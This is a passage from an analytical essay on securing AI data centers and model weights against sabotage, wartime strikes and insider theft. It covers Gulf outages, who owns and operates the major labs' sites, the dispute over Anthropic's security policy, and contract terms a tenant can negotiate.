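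Bahrain suffered further attacks. A second group of facilities in Bahrain failed in April, taking the whole region offline, and Iran struck again on July 21. By August, Iran and the United States had attacked at least five data centers in the Gulf region, including one in Iran, according to *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a CNN report published in Egypt Independent.

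Markovic (2026) reported in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* that on September 15, after more than six months, AWS concluded that it could not recover any data stored only in the Bahrain region or only in one of the three zones in the Emirates. AWS was still working on the other two zones and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

Customers who could move did so early. The ride and delivery app Careem moved to another region overnight. EnterpriseAM, a business news outlet, moved its website and restored missing data by hand from local copies while the bank ADCB's app was still down. According to AWS, most customers eventually restarted elsewhere from backups or from data they could still reach, but it did not say how many lost data permanently.

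AWS divides each region into availability zones, separate data centers meant to back one another up, and some of the affected customers had probably followed the usual advice to use more than one. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the drone strikes disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates at once, which broke standard recovery plans. The zones were far enough apart that a single fire or power cut was unlikely to disable more than one, but all three were within range of the same drones. A customer who had picked two zones at random had a one in three chance of picking both of the damaged ones.

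### An attack for $20,000 to $30,000

Before the war, Harris and Harris estimated in *America's Superintelligence Project* that an attacker could disable a $2 billion facility for more than six months on a budget of $20,000 to $30,000. This is the best-known estimate of what such damage would cost an attacker.

Harris and Harris based their estimate on two people's answers. In November 2024 they toured a data center with former special forces operators and intelligence professionals. One of the operators estimated that a strike destroying a key component would cost under $20,000, if the attacker already had the necessary parts. Harris and Harris then asked the site's head of security how long recovery would take, and he or she answered, "A year? Six months at least."

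Outsiders can check little of this. Harris and Harris don't name the site, and they removed the component and method from the public version, which is reasonable. Nobody tested the attack. The public version also doesn't explain the upper figure of $30,000, or whether the budget covers planning, people and failed attempts.

The recovery time is more believable than the price. The head of security knew the site, and six months is consistent with the waiting times for large equipment. The Gulf outages also lasted that long, although they followed repeated military attacks and repair crews had to work in a war zone. No comparable event supports the price. One operator also told Harris and Harris that simple, inexpensive additions to the building would block the cheapest versions of the attack, so the price applies at most to a site without them.

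### What an idle site costs

If a company writes off a $2 billion facility evenly over five years, the facility loses about $1.1 million of value each day, whether or not the machines run. Six idle months would therefore waste about $200 million. If the attack cost $30,000, the damage would be nearly 7,000 times what the attacker spent.

Destroying the equipment would cost the company more than leaving it idle. After two years the facility would still have a book value of $1.2 billion, and replacing it might cost more. If the accelerators survive, the company might move them to another building, which would cut the loss considerably.

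The $200 million doesn't include delayed research, which could matter more, though no accounting rule gives it a dollar value. A lab six months ahead of its nearest rival would lose that lead if it depended on that one site and the rival kept working.

If a six-month outage would cost $200 million, a protective measure costing $1 million a year roughly pays for itself by lowering the yearly chance of such an outage by half a percentage point. Insurance can't cover the whole risk. According to Egypt Independent, premiums for data centers are rising steeply, and some insurers are uncomfortable taking on certain risks.

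### When a state would rather stop a rival

A state can benefit from sabotage even if it has no use for the weights. If it lacks the accelerators to run a stolen model at scale, delaying the model's owner may help it more than a copy would. It might also want to stop the model from being finished because it fears what the model could do. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states would threaten to sabotage any rival that came close to dominance in AI, and that this threat could deter states from seeking dominance.

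An attacker can also steal first and sabotage afterward. National security professionals described to Harris and Harris a scenario in which China waits until an American lab is close to superintelligence, steals what it needs and then sabotages the lab's remaining work in a way it can deny. This is a forecast, but disguised sabotage has happened before. Around 2010, the Stuxnet malware, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program while showing their operators normal readings.

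Harris and Harris want data centers secure enough that a successful attacker would have to reveal itself, which would make a threat of retaliation credible. That threat would deter a state at peace more than one already at war; Iran, for example, openly claimed its strikes on Amazon.

### One large campus or several smaller sites?

A single campus is easier to find and more rewarding to attack than dispersed sites. In *Data Center Warfare* (2026), Vogt and Kollars expect the largest campuses to become high-value strategic targets. The United Arab Emirates seems to agree. Reuters reported in *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026) that a planned five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi would probably become a network of sites across the country. The report relies on anonymous sources, and G42, which leads the project, said that work was going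 as planned.

The argument for one campus is that its owner can concentrate protection there, since air defenses, underground halls and large stocks of spare parts cost too much to repeat at every small site. The same officials are considering air defenses and underground halls for the Emirates' project. Philip Wray, an insurer quoted by Egypt Independent, doubts that operators can do much to harden such buildings against bombs and drones. But hardening may work better against a small covert team than against a state's missiles.

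Whether to concentrate capacity at one site or spread it over several depends on the work, as an example with invented numbers shows. One company has a single hardened campus, where each attack has a 10% chance of disabling everything. Another spreads the same capacity and protection budget over five sites, where each attack has a 35% chance of disabling the site it hits. If each company is attacked five times, the second company's sites are attacked once each.

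| | One hardened campus | Five sites |
|---|---|---|
| One attack: average capacity lost | 10% | 7% |
| One attack: chance of stopping a run that needs all the capacity | 10% | 35% |
| Five attacks: average capacity lost | 41% | 35% |
| Five attacks: chance of stopping that run | 41% | 88% |

Spreading out over several sites therefore suits a company that mainly serves customers, since the remaining sites can keep working after an attack, while the hardened campus suits a large training run. A real campus has many buildings, and an attack may disable only some of them unless they all depend on the same equipment.

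An AI company that rents from several providers can be harmed by attacks that the providers' other customers provoke. Kahn notes that the US military runs some of its work on AWS, and Iran gave this as its reason for striking. A delivery app in Dubai lost service even though it had nothing to do with that work. An AI company on its own campus avoids this exposure but can still be a target itself. In April 2026, Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE, the first phase of the Abu Dhabi project, as a potential target.

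A company that both trains and serves models would probably do better to train on one hardened campus and serve customers from sites in different regions. It should store encrypted checkpoints well outside the area that a single war or blackout could affect. If the serving sites run a smaller model, they add no copies of the best one.

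## Which dependencies does owning the facility remove?

An AI company that owns its facility and runs it with its own staff no longer depends on an outside operator's technicians, administrators and executives, or on other tenants. It still depends on the makers of its chips and firmware, the engineers they send, the utilities and the fiber carriers, and it has to hire and vet a new team. Buying only the building removes little beyond the dependence on a landlord.

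The table starts from an AI company that rents computing from a cloud provider, which owns and runs the building and the servers. Under "building only", the AI company buys the building, but the provider still installs and runs its own servers there. Under "building and hardware", the AI company also buys the servers and hires a firm to run the site. In the last column, its own employees run everything. "Transferred" means the AI company's employees take over a job from outsiders, and "added" means the company relies on people it did not need before.

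| Party | Main risk | Building only | Building and hardware | Also running the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord | Outage | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Operator's executives | Both | Unchanged | Unchanged | Removed |
| Management network administrators | Both | Unchanged | Unchanged | Transferred |
| Repair technicians | Both | Unchanged | Unchanged | Transferred |
| Guards and cleaners | Both | Unchanged | Unchanged | Transferred, unless an outside firm supplies them |
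| Other tenants | Both | Unchanged | Removed | Removed |
| The AI company's existing staff and AI agents | Both | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| New facility staff | Both | Added: property managers | Added: hardware buyers too | Added: the whole site team |
| Builders of the new site | Both | Added | Added | Added |
| Chip designers, chip factories and server makers | Both | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
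| Firmware makers | Both | Unchanged | Unchanged, except for firmware the cloud provider wrote (removed) | The same |
| Engineers from hardware vendors | Both | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Software suppliers | Both | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Disposal firms | Theft, if a drive holds unencrypted data | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Vendors of power and cooling controls | Outage, or both if their systems can reach the servers | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
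| Suppliers of cooling, generators, batteries and fuel | Outage | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Electric utility, grid operator and water utility | Outage | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Fiber carriers | Outage | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Gas pipeline company and turbine makers | Outage | Added, if the site generates its own power | The same | The same |

### What the company gains and gives up

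Buying the building helps more against outages than against theft. The owner decides how many spare chillers to install and where the power lines enter, decisions CME could no longer make after it sold its data center. But the people who open the servers and log into them, and so could steal the weights, still work for someone else.

A company that buys its own servers can inspect them on delivery, choose which firmware versions to install, and shred old drives itself. It can also record every processor on the list of machines allowed to receive keys. A cloud customer mostly has to trust the provider to do these things.

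Buying the facility can also weaken security. Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that its staff cannot log into them. If a company moves from these to standard servers with ordinary management controllers, it chooses its own administrators, but each one has more control over the servers than an Amazon technician had. To restore the earlier level of protection, the company would have to build something like Nitro itself or use confidential computing.

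An AI company that runs the site itself no longer depends on the outside operator's executives, who are harder to guard against than the operator's technicians. A rule that two people must always be present works because neither controls the other, but an executive can assign both of them, change the shifts and order someone to edit the log. The AI company's own executives then have that power over the site, but they could already release the weights, so this adds no new dependency.

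Owning all the servers removes other tenants and the risk that an earlier customer left malicious firmware on a machine. Both return if the owner rents out spare capacity.

An organization that owns its facility still depends on vendor engineers, who may visit more often than they would at a large cloud provider. A large provider has repaired thousands of similar servers and can fix many faults itself, while a new team will probably call the manufacturer.

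The number of new people can be large. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan in November 2025 to build data centers in Texas and New York, it expected the sites to create about 800 permanent jobs and 2,400 construction jobs. Suppose, for illustration, that one worker in 500 would help a thief. The chance that at least one of the 800 permanent workers would help is then 80%. If only 100 of them can enter the server rooms, the chance that at least one of those 100 would help is 18%. A company that runs its own site can therefore gain more by keeping people out of the server rooms than by vetting its whole staff a little better.

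A dedicated building also makes the model weights easier for a thief to find. In a large cloud region, a corrupt technician first has to find out which of many thousands of servers hold the model, whereas most of the servers at the AI company's own site might hold it.

### The dispute over Anthropic's security policy

In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that executives at Anthropic's cloud providers could obtain the company's model weights. The debate that followed was about both what those executives could do and whether Anthropic had promised to stop them.

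The promise was in version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, dated May 14, 2025. For models that need its third safety level, Anthropic said it would be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The promise covered criminal hackers, terrorist groups, corporate espionage teams and internal employees, among others. It excluded about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and state programs that specifically target Anthropic.

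It also excluded "sophisticated" insiders, meaning those with lasting access, or the right to request temporary access, "to systems that process model weights". The policy was unclear about whether an insider had to work for Anthropic. It separately required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard in a partner's environment.

Habryka's case went as follows:

1. The policy covers corporate espionage teams, which would include any at Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
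2. All three companies run Claude in many ordinary data centers.
3. With a senior executive's backing, such a team could alter the access logs, or redirect a new Claude server to a machine of its choice. Habryka doubted that Anthropic had its own cameras there or logs that nobody could tamper with.
4. A competent team with unlimited physical access could then extract the weights.
5. Anthropic was therefore probably breaking its own policy.

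Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied the same protections in every environment, including clouds, and had made no exceptions. Habryka asked whether Anthropic was confident that no provider could extract the weights, even with help from high-level executives. According to Habryka, Clinton answered briefly that the May update addressed the concern by excluding sophisticated insiders.

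Holden Karnofsky, also at Anthropic, agreed that the policy did not cover this threat. He thought it natural to count people at partner companies as insiders, citing a CISA page on insider threats. He also doubted that the cloud providers had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that executives would approve such a theft until AI was far more capable. For models at this level, he worried mainly about terrorists acting alone or in small groups.

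Habryka objected that the broad definition would exclude about 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas readers of the policy had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky did not believe that thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access to the weights. But the policy referred to access to the machines, which a data center manager can have without permission to read what is on them.

Karnofsky then acknowledged having meant authorized access, and did not know why the policy used the other wording. This weakened Anthropic's defense, because if only people with permission to access the weights count as sophisticated insiders, the exclusion doesn't apply to an executive who gets them without permission. Karnofsky guessed, without being confident, that such a person would find it quite difficult to extract the weights, and promised to push for clearer wording in the next version.

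Habryka thought a theft of this kind was unlikely and did not consider Anthropic's choice especially reckless. He called its reading of "insider" a stretch but "not wholly inconsistent", and was about 75% confident that a neutral judge would prefer his own reading. He suggested an explicit exception for the major providers, a different word for the excluded group, or at least a definition of "insider".

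They also disagreed about whether Microsoft would have a motive to steal the weights. Max Hodak, a technology entrepreneur, told Habryka that Microsoft would risk far more than it could gain, and that its executives could go to prison. Habryka replied with a hypothetical in which 30% of Microsoft's share price depends on having the best model, stealing the weights raises its chance of having the best model by 10 percentage points, and the chance of getting caught is 10%. The expected gain is then 3% of the company's value, so the theft would be financially worthwhile if getting caught cost the company less than 30% of its value. This calculation leaves out the risk of prison, which executives also care about.

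Habryka estimated a roughly 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. That year has passed without a public report of an attempt, as one would expect either way.

Habryka had the stronger case about the wording once Karnofsky explained what he had meant. Neither side could publicly prove whether the theft was feasible, but the memory attacks of 2025 make the possibility hard to dismiss. One commenter defended the providers by citing Nitro, which protects well against a corrupt administrator but less well against a team that can open the servers for as long as it likes.

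In February 2026, Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0, which moved much of the detail about safeguards into a separate roadmap and regular risk reports. This is in line with Karnofsky's comment that the old policy was probably too specific. Because Anthropic redacted caveats in its August 2026 risk report, outsiders can't tell how well its controls would work against a cloud provider's executives.

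Changing the definition of an insider would clarify what Anthropic had promised, but the same people could still access the machines. To stop depending on them to keep the weights confidential, Anthropic would have to move its weights out of their data centers or use hardware that prevents them from reading the weights.

### Three parties who don't trust one another

The dispute was about two of the three sides in the "Trust Dilemma" that Guo and Tomlinson describe among model owners, operators and users. Each side's precautions can interfere with another's. For example, an operator can find malicious code more easily by inspecting the owner's software and the users' programs, but the owner and users may want to keep these private.

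If the AI company runs the site, it is both the model's owner and the operator, which removes the conflict between owner and operator. The company can scan its own software as closely as it likes without revealing the weights to anyone new.

Users may be worse off when an AI company owns the facility. Some cloud providers promise that a model's maker can't see what customers send to the model. A hospital might rely on that promise because it already trusts its cloud provider with patient records. Once the AI company runs the machines, the hospital has to trust that company instead, unless confidential computing keeps the company from seeing the data.

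The company also takes over the operator's job of protecting the site from its users. Guo and Tomlinson warn of tenants that escape from their virtual machines, spy on neighbors through side channels, slow down shared equipment, or deliberately strain the power and cooling. A site with one tenant has no rival companies on its servers, but AI agents may run code there for thousands of customers, so the company has to keep that code away from the machines that hold the weights, as a cloud provider would.

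### What a new team does to the risk of theft

A worked example can show how much the risk of theft depends on the quality of the new team. It uses invented yearly theft risks of 2% from the operator's staff, 1% from hardware service engineers, 1% from firmware and 2% from the AI company's existing staff. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − (0.98 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.98), or 5.9%.

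| Who runs the site | Risk from site staff | Total yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Outside operator | 2% | 5.9% |
| Careful in-house team | 1% | 4.9% |
| Weaker in-house team | 3% | 6.8% |
| Perfect in-house team | 0% | 4.0% |
| Outside operator, with confidential computing | 0.5% | 4.4% |

Even a perfect team would cut the total by only a third, because the other three risks would remain. A careful team lowers the total by one percentage point, and a weaker team raises it by about as much. Confidential computing lowers the total more than the careful team does in this example, but only because it is assumed to stop three quarters of the thefts by the operator's staff.

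New teams also take time to become good at the job. Suppose the in-house team brings a 3% risk in its first year, 2% in its second and 1% in each year after that. Its total risk since the move would take three years to match what the outside operator would have brought. A company could avoid most of the early risk by running an older model at the new site until the team has gained experience.

The table applies only if the company removes the weights from the outside operator's machines. If the company keeps using the cloud and adds a site of its own, with a careful team at 1% and separate hardware service engineers at 1%, the total rises from 5.9% to 7.7%, and the owned site protects only the models that the company keeps off the cloud. This arrangement is probably more common than leaving the cloud, since AI companies are short of computing power and seldom give up capacity.

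### Who owns the real sites?

The largest AI companies mostly rent their data centers, and several firms usually share the roles of owner and operator. The clearest recent evidence is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26 for its stock market listing.

According to its IPO filing, Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. By the end of June, it had also signed leases worth about $321.4 billion that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*).

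The filing calls Anthropic's newer approach "Anthropic Direct". *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes this as essentially setting up its own data centers, but also reports that outside partners will secure the land, power and buildings and will manage the sites. Anthropic leases the chips directly instead of buying time on a cloud provider's machines. At these sites it therefore depends on another operator's staff instead of a cloud provider's.

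One reason for the change is that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are Anthropic's suppliers, investors, customers and competitors. The filing warns that they could put their own computing needs first, and that they may "gain insight" into Anthropic's business. A provider can learn a good deal without reading any weights. For example, it might be able to tell when a large training run begins from the number of accelerators in use.

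Anthropic described the Fluidstack sites in Texas and New York as custom built for its own work. Anthropic's prospectus names Fluidstack, a cloud company, as a provider of data center development and operations. Lockwood, a supercomputer specialist, tentatively suggests that a third party develops the land and puts up the building, Fluidstack installs and runs the accelerators, and Anthropic runs its software on them. Google has agreed to step in if Fluidstack can't pay its lease. So the confidentiality of any weights there probably depends on Fluidstack's technicians and administrators, while the developer and Google mainly affect whether the sites stay open.

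The chips can have a different owner again. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* describes a company set up to own more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU accelerators and lease them to Anthropic. Investors lent the company $34.5 billion. The lenders have no reason to enter a server room. If Anthropic stopped paying, they could repossess the machines, but they couldn't read the weights as long as the disks were encrypted and the machines had been switched off first.

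Equipment leases run for five years, and the machines may then go to another customer. At the end of a lease, Anthropic would have to clear the machines' memory, remove them from its list of approved hardware and, ideally, keep or destroy the drives.

**Theseus.** In August 2026, Anthropic announced another arrangement with two investors, Macquarie Asset Management and GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves. Macquarie (2026) says that their new company, Theseus Infrastructure, will develop, operate and lease sites to Anthropic as the main tenant. GIC's stake doesn't by itself give Singapore's government access to the weights. That risk depends more on whom Theseus hires, how far its role as operator extends into the server rooms, and whether its owners can influence either.

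A data center's landlord can also be a separate company. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites a filing by the developer TeraWulf that records a 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts at a campus in Kentucky.

**Colossus.** SpaceX comes closer to owning everything. It runs its Colossus sites and, according to Forlini, owns the Nvidia accelerators there. But a rival, Anthropic, rents computing there for Claude, according to The Daily Memphian's *Anthropic paying $15B a year to rent Memphis data center from SpaceX*. Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's prospectus as stating that the company was training its own model, Grok 5, at Colossus II while giving Anthropic capacity at both sites. Either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice.

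For Anthropic, this arrangement combines the executive problem from the 2025 dispute with a serious availability dependency. SpaceX's managers control machines that run a competitor's model, and they can end the arrangement in 90 days. Anthropic could copy its weights elsewhere in a day, but finding as many accelerators might take far longer than 90 days. SpaceX also has to keep Anthropic's software away from Grok.

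OpenAI's best-known site, in Abilene, Texas, involves even more companies. According to announcements and press reports from 2024 and 2025, the energy company Lancium supplied the land and Crusoe built the data center. A joint venture of Crusoe and two investment firms owns the buildings and leases them to Oracle, which buys the accelerators and sells the computing to OpenAI. If those accounts still hold, OpenAI owns none of the main parts of the site, and the secrecy of OpenAI's weights depends most on Oracle's administrators.

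| Site | Land and building | Accelerators | Who runs it | Whose models run there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluidstack sites | A third-party developer, probably | Lessors, at least for some | Fluidstack | Anthropic's |
| Theseus sites (planned) | Theseus | Not announced | Theseus, at least the building | Anthropic's |
| Colossus and Colossus II | xAI bought the Colossus II building in 2025; title to the first building is unclear | SpaceX | SpaceX | SpaceX's and Anthropic's |
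| Abilene | Lancium's campus; a joint venture's buildings | Oracle | Oracle, with Crusoe responsible for the building | OpenAI's |

None of these arrangements gives Anthropic or OpenAI what the last column of the ownership table describes. SpaceX has most of it, but not the removal of other tenants.

### What can a tenant get by contract?

A tenant can get many of the protections in the SL5 draft by contract, especially if it takes a whole building and negotiates before construction starts. A customer in an ordinary cloud region can get far fewer.

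| Measure | Customer in a shared cloud region | Tenant of a purpose-built site | Owner who runs the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shielded rooms with interlocked doors | Rarely | Yes, if the contract specifies them before construction | Yes |
| Vetted staff who work in pairs | Only as the provider chooses | Yes, but the operator employs them | Yes |
| Isolated network with a physical limit on outgoing data | No, because the provider's network serves everyone | Yes, if the tenant designs the network | Yes |
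| Choice of firmware and startup checks | No | Yes, if the tenant controls the servers | Yes |
| Security rules for the suppliers' own suppliers | Only as the provider chooses | Partly, through the operator's contracts | Partly, through its own contracts |
| Accelerators that decrypt the weights themselves | No | No, until a chip maker sells them | No, until a chip maker sells them |

Timing matters as much as bargaining power, because secure buildings and new chip features take years to arrange. Anthropic's prospectus describes securing data center space early and committing to most of the chips later. This helps the company get capacity, but the walls, shielding and cable routes may be fixed before it knows which accelerators will go inside. Some of its power and data center agreements last 20 years, four times as long as the equipment leases, so a weak security clause could outlast several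 generations of hardware.

A tenant has to write the security measures it wants into the contract, because requiring a standard certificate isn't enough. The Foundation for American Innovation found that the most widely used security standards were not designed with AI training in mind. A landlord could pass every audit the contract names and still let one technician work alone beside servers running a model.

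The tenant also has to be able to check the operator's promises. It will notice a power outage and can claim compensation if the operator has broken a promise about power, but it may never find out that the operator has stopped vetting its technicians, and compensation would not undo the theft of weights. A useful contract would let the tenant install its own cameras, keep its own entry logs and visit unannounced.

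A tenant could also require that every pair of people with access to the servers include one of its own employees and one of the operator's. The operator's executives could then no longer arrange for two of their own people to be alone with the servers. The tenant would get much of the protection of running the facility itself, but would only have to pay for a few escorts per shift.

The contract should also name the person who decides whether the site is secure enough. Thiergart and colleagues assign this decision to the chief security officer or the site's security manager. At a leased site, that manager might work for the operator and lose a bonus if the opening is late. The tenant should insist on appointing its own security manager.

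Operators show some sign of preparing for such demands. Thiergart and colleagues thank Fluidstack's security chief and Anthropic's Clinton, among others, for their help, but state that this does not imply endorsement of the draft.

Anthropic's position at Colossus is much weaker than at a custom-built site. xAI, which later became part of SpaceX, designed the first Colossus for its own models and had it running long before Anthropic arrived, so Anthropic could not negotiate the design of the walls or the network before construction. It can still ask for escorts, logs and machines that SpaceX does not share with anyone else, but a tenant on 90 days' notice has limited leverage.

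Some designs require control over nearly every component. The clearest example is RAND's August 2026 proposal for secure inference data centers, which would run finished models but not train them. RAND proposes a "concept-to-circuit" method, in which designers start from what the site must do and work down to the individual circuits, leaving out every unnecessary feature. The site would consist of strictly separated parts, with one-way links to control the flow of data. RAND also proposes formal verification of the most critical components and of the rules that govern traffic between the parts, which means proving mathematically that a design meets its specification.

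No customer could get RAND's design from an ordinary cloud region. The design depends on few features and fixed software, and one unplanned update could invalidate a proof. A cloud provider builds general-purpose servers for thousands of customers and updates its software constantly.

A company could own its site outright and still not have such a design. If it fills the building with standard servers, it also gets the manufacturers' firmware, management controllers and unused features. A tenant could come closer by commissioning a purpose-built site and writing the specification itself, even if an investment fund owned the site.

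RAND says proven technology is enough to build such a site today, and recommends starting on detailed designs and prototypes. Whoever commissions one will need to control later changes as well as the original plans. If a landlord could replace a network switch or a cooling controller without the tenant's approval, the site might no longer match the design verified using RAND's method.
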